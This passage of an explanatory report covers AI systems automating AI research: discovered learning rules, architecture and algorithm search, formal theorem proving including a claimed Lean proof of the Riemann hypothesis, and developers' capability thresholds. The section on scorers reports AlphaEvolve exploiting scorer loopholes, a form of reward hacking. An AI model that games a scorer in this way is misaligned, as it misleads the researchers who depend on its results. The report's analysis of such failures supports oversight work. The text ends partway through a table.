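Searches for better learning rules are the closest to AI research because they discover methods for training AI systems. People have hand-designed almost all the rules for adjusting an agent in reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind searched for one automatically.

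In their system, a second neural network acts as the learning rule. It takes in a sequence of an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and outputs targets for what the agent should predict and do. The agent adjusts its weights towards those targets. Many agents learn this way in many environments, while an outer training program adjusts the rule so that the agents collect more reward. The program space here is the set of possible weights for the rule network, and the scorer is the reward.

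The discovered rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. It also did better than several leading methods on tests that had played no part in the search, so its advantage extends beyond one set of games. But games provide a continual score that is easy to compute, and the paper does not show that the rule improves the training of language models, where rewards are often scarcer and less reliable.

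*Discovering multiagent learning algorithms with large language models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in a similar search, for settings where several agents learn at once.

The evidence for automated architecture discovery is weaker. Zoph and Le's controller designed networks in 2016, but Li and Talwalkar found in 2019 that random search did about as well as leading methods of this kind on standard tests. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much bolder claim for a system that used language models to propose, code and test new designs for linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 hours of chip time, and the paper reports 106 designs that beat earlier ones.

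The results are much weaker than the title suggests. The experiments used small models, so the designs may not help large ones. Each design's score also depended partly on a language model's rating. Liu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs grew linearly with computing time, and called this a scaling law for scientific discovery. But random search would also produce linear growth if a constant fraction of its designs succeeded. The evidence would be more convincing if a frontier developer adopted one of the designs, or if a large model trained with one beat an equally well-tuned standard model.

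### What a 1% saving is worth

Most of these discoveries have little bearing on AI progress. Better bounds on Ramsey numbers don't make models cheaper to train, and the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices probably doesn't either. Faster kernels, better scheduling and better chips help because they give developers more useful computing for the same money. A new learning rule could matter more if it works at scale.

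The 1% cut in Gemini's training time is typical in size for a direct effect, and would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so the same cut would have saved it about $5 million. That is an excellent return on a few days of automated search, and the saving recurs each time the company trains a similar model.

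A 1% saving is small compared with the usual pace of progress. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, the rate Amodei suggested, ordinary progress produces a 1% saving in about two and a half days (365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 4). Matching a full year of that progress would take about 138 separate 1% savings. Across the range that Bengio and colleagues cite, twofold to sixfold a year, a 1% saving equals about two to five days of progress.

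More work on the same kernel wouldn't save much more time. If running it 23% faster cut training time by 1%, the kernel took up only about 5% of the total, and by Amdahl's law no faster version could save more than that. Larger gains would have to come from many parts of the system, or from a new method that changes how much training a model needs. The months of engineering time saved may matter more than the 1%, since the engineers can spend them on other work.

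The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms* reports another route that DeepMind considers possible, which is to train future language models on what AlphaEvolve learns. That might improve the model that proposes algorithms, but the claim comes with no measurement.

### Scorers that fail and problems without one

Algorithm searches are also prone to reward hacking. Suppose a problem calls for a function that never falls below zero. A simple scorer can't check every point, so it checks a thousand. A program can then get a record score with a function that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve exploiting loopholes like this, as well as mistakes by cheap language models used in a scorer.

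Even a scorer that measures success accurately can guide a search poorly. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, the obvious score, the number of touching pairs, gives no credit for bringing two cylinders closer together, so it doesn't show whether the search is nearing a new contact. Georgiev and colleagues made faster progress with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

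Formal proof can be used to score programs that can't be run. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that teams of Gemini 4 agents had found algorithms that need fewer resources on quantum computers, which are still too small to run many of them. The agents had to prove that each program did its job within a stated resource limit, and a proof checker verified the proofs, according to Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026). For most of the tasks, the score was the number of error-protected quantum bits multiplied by the number of one resource-intensive type of operation. By this measure, the requirements fell by a factor of 290 for one routine and 11.8 for a circuit for simulating nuclear fusion. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the figures are the company's own.

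Much of AI research is harder to score than a kernel. To score a new training recipe for a frontier model, a developer would have to train the model. An AlphaEvolve search that tried 2,000 candidates at 100 hours each would use 200,000 hours of computing. A single month-long training run on 10,000 chips uses about 7 million chip-hours, so testing thousands of recipes at full size is infeasible. Developers have to score recipes on small models, and the recipes that score best there may not work best on large ones.

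Nobody knows how to write a scorer for some other research decisions, such as which abilities a model should have or whether an explanation of its behaviour is correct. Novikov and colleagues also exclude problems that need experiments by hand. Even where a scorer is possible, writing it can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours, perhaps because most of their problems came from published mathematics, which already defined what a better answer was.

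## Automated theorem proving

A proof checker is one of the most reliable automatic scorers, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. But much of what people call automated theorem proving doesn't use a proof checker, and some of it doesn't use AI.

### Four kinds of theorem proving

A person gives a classical prover some assumptions and a statement to prove, and the program searches for a proof by combining the assumptions using logical rules until it reaches the statement. These programs do well at short arguments from a few assumptions, but the number of combinations grows so fast that they usually can't find longer arguments.

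Automated theorem proving is the oldest approach. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In 1965 John Alan Robinson showed that a single inference rule, resolution, could replace many. It derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". A resolution prover assumes that the statement to be proved is false and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, that three particular equations are enough to define the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1930s. EQP's successful search took about eight days.

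With a proof assistant, a person writes the main steps of a proof in a formal language, the software fills in routine details, and a proof checker verifies the result. Mathematicians have used these tools when a proof was too long or intricate for colleagues to check with confidence. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* recounts that the four colour theorem, about colouring maps, was proved in 1976 but had no formal proof until 2005. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres.

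Fields Medalist Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own proofs. Slides from the Lean project (2026) report that a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Such projects used to be slow. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one in which software engineers volunteered a few free weekend hours to prove one small piece at a time.

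Language models can write informal proofs, in the mix of prose and formulas that mathematicians use. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI tried all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. A specialist can take days to reject a fluent proof that has one false step.

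Other models write formal proofs, which a program can check immediately. If a step fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Wolfram Cloud's *AI for Mathematics* distinguishes this from autoformalisation, in which a model translates existing mathematics into code for a proof assistant. In many recent results, a model combines the two by finding an argument in ordinary language and then formalising it.

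### What a proof checker verifies

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a way to prove software correct. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems written in it. One of de Moura's examples is the statement that the square of an odd number is odd. With Mathlib, a version of it takes four lines:

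```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, n = 2 * m + 1
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * m * m + 2 * m, by ring⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2*m* + 1 for some whole number *m*. The second states the theorem, and the other two prove it. They take the *m* for which *n* = 2*m* + 1 and use 2*m*² + 2*m* as the corresponding number for *n*². If *n* is 7, then *m* is 3, the new number is 24, and 2 × 24 + 1 is 49. The command `ring` confirms that the algebra works for every *m*.

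Commands like `ring` are called tactics, which are programs that write out a much longer proof in elementary steps. Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but these bugs matter little because a separate proof checker examines the steps afterwards. Lean users call this checker the kernel, and it is small enough for people to inspect closely. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

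A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If the first line above had `2*m` in place of `2*m + 1`, the theorem would be about even numbers, but Lean would still accept a correct proof of it under the name `odd_square`.

The checker also accepts extra assumptions. The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of unsolved problems in Lean that includes the Riemann hypothesis in one line, with the word `sorry` in place of a proof, which tells Lean to treat the statement as proved for now. A user could instead declare the hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one step, and the reasoning would be valid. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, so this trick is easy to catch, but someone has to look at those assumptions.

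In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a user who had announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis conceded that he had rushed out the first version and had not understood how Lean handles a function's domain. He said his new version contained a proof of the hypothesis instead of "just a def", and no longer used `sorry` or added axioms. Even when the user is sincere, code that compiles is weak evidence for a famous result until other people have examined the statement and the assumptions.

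### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025). They began with a neural network trained on code and mathematical text, then trained it further on human-written Lean proofs.

People had written far too few formal problems for AlphaProof to train on, so a Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. A translation that changed the original problem could still be useful, because it was a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

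AlphaProof searches a tree of possible tactics to find a proof. At each point, Lean displays what remains to be proved. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and the search program tries the promising ones first, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores moves in chess. Some tactics split a goal into parts, such as one for even numbers and one for odd numbers. AlphaProof has to prove every part, so its search uses the hardest part to estimate how close the whole goal is to being proved.

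The reward comes from Lean. Only a complete proof or disproof counts as success, and each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof with ten tactics scores −10, which is better than one with fifteen. After each round, the training program adjusts the network to favour the tactics that worked and to estimate more accurately how far a proof is from completion. The workflow is recursive because the network trained on one round of proofs writes the next round.

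For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof trains on these alongside the original, and what it learns from the easier variants may be enough to solve the original problem.

AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had nine hours for all six. Still, the method removed the main obstacle to training on proofs, the need for people to write or mark them.

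### From false alarms to hundreds of results

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which AI developers have used as a test. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had found solutions that had already been published. Weil deleted the post. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, the correction came from Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main online list of Erdős problems. Bloom's list could mark a problem as open simply because he knew of no solution.

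In the same month, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a counterexample to a conjecture for which Erdős had offered $1,000, and ChatGPT wrote a formal proof that Lean accepted. While preparing their paper, they discovered that another mathematician had published a different counterexample decades before Erdős first posed the question. The formal proof was valid, but a proof checker cannot determine whether a result is new.

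The next major claim held up. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mentat reports that nine mathematicians, including Bloom, signed a paper verifying the result.

Formalisation then became much faster. In June Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, guided ChatGPT to a complete Lean proof of the unit-distance result. A mathematician whose account skybrian reposted found some of the code horrible and some of it decent. He wrote that formalising global class field theory, an advanced part of number theory, had seemed a fantasy a year earlier. According to a forum thread started by jlebar (2026), Anthropic's researchers said in September they had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human project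 to do the same, called the achievement extraordinary.

OpenAI also released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's description, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* in the newsletter thezvi, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an earlier model. That figure covers only the model's output on the problems it solved, not its failures or the time people spent preparing the manuscripts.

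On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in the release, which mathematicians call "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, which anyone can check by computer. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so they still need expert readers.

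One of the results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. The model's proof used many familiar ideas that, in his view, people had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine.

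### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the zeros of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is never off by much more than √*x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error in the estimate to about 1.1 million.

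On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He linked to a proof in Lean and published no conventional paper. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in patterns such as numbers ending in 7.

Few people had expected this so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had put a 10% chance on another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao had suggested about five weeks earlier that the Riemann hypothesis might not be solved until 2050.

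In an account quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, from the newsletter thezvi, Alpöge credits himself with the general direction of the work and Claude with most of the later breakthroughs. They began in earnest on 6 October. They modeled their proof on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a similar question in a simpler setting. Stepanov relied on a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had the idea to combine two methods that worked in a toy version of the problem, and guided the search to a setting where they might work again.

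There, a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the missing technique. Claude suggested how long the chain should be: about √*X* steps when the sum over primes runs up to *X*. Much simplified, each step adds a fixed gain, while part of the cost grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a chain of *m* steps shows that

*m* × error ≤ *X* + *m*²

Dividing by *m* gives error ≤ *X*/*m* + *m*. If *X* is a million, 100 steps limit the error to 10,100, and 1,000 steps limit it to 2,000. The bound is always smallest when *m* = √*X*, where it equals 2√*X*, about the size of error that the hypothesis allows. The real proof needs a vast amount of other mathematics to establish anything like the starting inequality.

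Alpöge says he reached the main breakthrough on 15 November and the generalised hypothesis a day later. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which he admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. He had based his explanation of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

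### How people checked the proof

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the size of the code as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the declaration, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in full. The declaration sets out four criteria: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

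Experts had examined the formal statement long before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they and others added it to Mathlib. The statement covers every zero except the negative even integers and the number 1. In ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there and the statement excludes that point. An author who misses such a detail can easily state a different theorem.

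To rule out a mismatch, volunteers wrote a new file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people also compiled the code, got the same raw proof file, and ran the proof checkers on it. This file contains no executable instructions, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with the checks.

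Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. According to Head Topics, one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, passed every file, although five hit a limit on computing steps and needed a second run with a higher limit. Sutherland found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether it could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a good way to catch a faulty definition.

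The joint statement lists Lean's official checker among those that had accepted the exported proof, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that checker was still going on 22 November. Other people may have finished theirs sooner. The discrepancy matters little because con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

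The formal statement is now very hard to doubt, because an error would have to go undetected by several programs that different people wrote in different languages. However, *Гипотеза Римана* notes that the checks cover Dirichlet L-functions but not broader families of functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend to those families.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he apologised and said the figure had been a joke. The proof was unaffected, but he acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

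On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two shorter versions of the proof. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. This kind of rewriting suits AI systems because a proof checker can confirm after every cut that the proof is still valid.

A short formal proof can still be hard to follow. Rubinstein has been writing an account of the ideas for mathematicians with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His 22 November version ran to 265 pages and lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that by December no journal had published a complete account.

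Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Conrad had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who had spent almost 12 years on a different proof without AI and released an incomplete draft the same day. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The formal proof is enough for anyone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians had valued the problem largely for the new ideas they expected a proof to contain, and people need time to extract them.

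The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, its president, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq in the same week. He wrote that he had messaged its chief executive, Amodei, to ask whether he could announce the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links this to the coming flotation. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it would be wrong. He and Anthropic were also rivals of OpenAI, and he had disputed credit with OpenAI for work on the Navier–Stokes equations, another Millennium Prize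 problem.

None of this makes the proof less reliable, since anyone with enough computing power can check it. But a proof checker can't confirm who had which idea, how many approaches failed or how much computing he and Claude used to find the proof. For those details, the public relies mainly on the word of an employee whose company benefits if Claude gets the credit. His account is at least specific, and he volunteers that he didn't understand parts of the result.

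### In what sense the proof was automated

Different parts of the project had different degrees of automation:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge |
| Finding a general approach | Mostly Alpöge, working with Claude |
| Making the approach work | Mostly Claude |
| Writing the proof in Lean | Claude and Alpöge; he gives no exact division |
| Checking the proof | Programs, run by volunteers |
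| Confirming that the statement was right | People, with comparison tools |
| Shortening the proof | Anthropic researchers and Claude |
| Explaining it | Rubinstein, with three AI systems; unfinished |

On Epoch AI's scale, the technical work near the end would probably rate a 4, since Claude did most of it while a person supervised. It might rate higher if Alpöge could no longer judge what Claude was doing. The project as a whole would rate lower. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared it to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison fits Alpöge's account of the early weeks better than his account of the last few days.

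More detailed records would help. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, labelled every paragraph of one of his papers as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts. The Decoder points out that the boundary between human and AI work is unclear even then, because somebody wrote the prompts and chose which output to keep. For the Riemann proof, the most informative experiment would be to give the same version of Claude only the problem, without Alpöge's two ideas, and see how far it got.

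### Whether theorem proving belongs with AI research automation

The best reason to include theorem proving is that formal proofs are good training material. A model trained on problems with known answers can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still earn the reward. A proof checker examines every step. It also needs no answer key, so a model can practise on problems that nobody has solved. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested because they see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

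It is unclear how far skill at proofs carries over to other reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI. Understanding AI describes this as possible, but also suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

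Theorem proving can also contribute to algorithms. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists coding theory, which is used to protect data from errors, and lattice cryptography among the fields where Astra produced results. Both fields matter more to computing in general than to training AI models. Theorem proving contributes more directly when proofs are used to score candidates in an algorithm search, as they were for Google DeepMind's quantum programs. So far, theorems have made little visible difference to the cost of training a model.

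Software verification may turn out to be more useful. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The system then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original. This theorem covers every file below that size, whereas a test suite can try only some of them.

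The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or the program to be fast, though. A "compressor" that left its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. The system also had to pass zlib's ordinary tests, which cover some of what the theorem omits. If agents proved their code correct in this way, engineers at AI companies could spend less time on review, but they would still have to decide what the code should do.

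The main argument against including theorem proving is that most AI research has no scorer as good as a proof checker. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof in about three minutes, whereas a full-size test of a training recipe can take millions of chip-hours and still give an ambiguous result. A mathematician who discards a false lemma loses only time, but a failed training run uses up scarce compute, and researchers can rarely avoid such runs by proving a theorem instead.

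This objection is strong, but it applies less to the Riemann proof than to an olympiad problem. A proof checker can verify each intermediate result, but it can't measure whether those results are leading towards the goal. For about six weeks, Alpöge and Claude had to judge which approaches were worth pursuing without a score. That is closer to the open-ended research that agents failed at in the shadow evaluations. The proof would be stronger evidence that models can do such research if Claude had chosen the initial direction itself and if mathematics did not define success so clearly.

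If AI research automation is defined by its purpose, AlphaProof generating practice problems counts, and so would an agent verifying a training program. Alpöge's proof does not count, but Anthropic would be automating part of its research if it had Claude turn the proof into exercises for the next model.

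## Where developers and governments set their thresholds

A use of AI can count as research automation without being risky enough to need new safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards. All three have thresholds for AI research, but those thresholds measure different things, so a model could cross one company's threshold and fall short of another's. The main laws in Europe and California leave companies to choose the levels themselves.

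### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement is the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, such as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people.

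Until April 2025, OpenAI treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. It gave self-improvement its own category because AI capabilities might accelerate in ways that are hard to track, with consequences that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to undo. Each category has two levels, High and Critical.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The fixed date is useful because many small improvements might never cross the threshold if OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one.

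OpenAI's Critical threshold is recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by meeting either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is that the model speeds up progress to five times its 2024 pace and sustains this for several months. At that pace, an advance like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks.

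If OpenAI waited three months to confirm the lagging indicator, a fivefold acceleration, it would by then have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. Early warning therefore depends on the leading indicator, which is much vaguer. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework has no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from a model that is superhuman at narrow tasks. The objection is fair, since Claude already far outperforms skilled people at one narrow task, speeding up a small training program.

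At High, the framework's table requires only stronger security controls for self-improvement. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. Their omission from the self-improvement row is odd, because an agent that does AI research works inside the company and could affect later models. OpenAI presents High as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. Elsewhere, the framework proposes a report on safeguards against misalignment as a possible response when a model rated High in any category can also act for long periods without direction.

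At the Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it doesn't say what those would be. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

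OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which dates largely from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels for the models it released in November.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's levels

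Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two numbered levels for AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It set the AI R&D-5 threshold at two years of such growth in one year, which is 35², or about 1,200-fold, and rounded this to 1,000-fold.

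Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the comparison with an entry-level researcher. Its threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic applies the threshold to AI research, one of those fields, by asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

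Effective compute can grow simply because a company buys more chips, so a very large purchase could have pushed growth towards the old AI R&D-5 figure even if AI systems had done none of the research. The newer criterion excludes such growth by counting only acceleration "caused by AI", but someone then has to work out how much of any acceleration came from AI.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for automation and acceleration. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, the acceleration level can only be confirmed afterward.

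| Threshold | What it measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Equivalence to a human worker | A mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Ability of an agent | Superhuman research scientist |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Acceleration | Fivefold, for several months |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (until 2026) | Equivalence to a human worker | Entry-level remote researcher |
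| Anthropic, version 3 as applied to AI research | Acceleration | Sustained twofold, caused by AI |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Full automation | Any team working on improving AI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Acceleration | Substantially faster than in the past |

### Crossing one threshold and not another

Three made-up companies show how these measures can give different results. At each, a typical research project used to take 200 hours, divided between researchers' work and waiting for chips to run experiments. Suppose projects run one after another, and a company's progress depends only on how many it finishes.

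| Company | Before AI | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 hours of work, 100 of waiting | 50 hours of work, 100 of waiting | 1.33 times |
| B | 180 hours of work, 20 of waiting | 60 hours of work, 20 of waiting | 2.5 times |
| C | 60 hours of work, 140 of waiting | No human work, 140 hours of waiting | 1.43 times |

Company A has given every researcher the equivalent of a good engineer. If the work divides perfectly between them, the two can do it in half the time. The company has reached something like OpenAI's High level, but its research runs only a third faster, well short of Anthropic's criterion of a twofold speedup.

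Company B has more than doubled its pace, so it crosses Anthropic's threshold if the speed-up lasts. It would not meet Google DeepMind's automation level, because people still do a third of the original work. It also would not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold acceleration.

Company C no longer needs researchers for these projects. If its agents can replace a whole team at about the same cost, it has reached Google DeepMind's automation level. It hasn't doubled its pace, because it still has to wait for the chips. It may not reach OpenAI's Critical level either. OpenAI describes that level as fully automated research, but its two indicators require a superhuman agent or a fivefold acceleration, and Company C's agents could be only as good as the people they replaced.

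Thresholds for acceleration can't replace thresholds for automation, because Company C's people could lose oversight of its research without the pace doubling. Of the three developers, Google DeepMind separates acceleration from automation most clearly.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family below High for self-improvement. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for difficult projects and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

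OpenAI determined that Astra, but not Sol, meets the High threshold for self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with that rating, according to the system card, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. An unreleased model could have reached High earlier. Both models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical capabilities.

The card describes five tests of self-improvement:

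| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a GPU-style kernel for an OpenAI chip that beats a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at one task, with limited time and compute |
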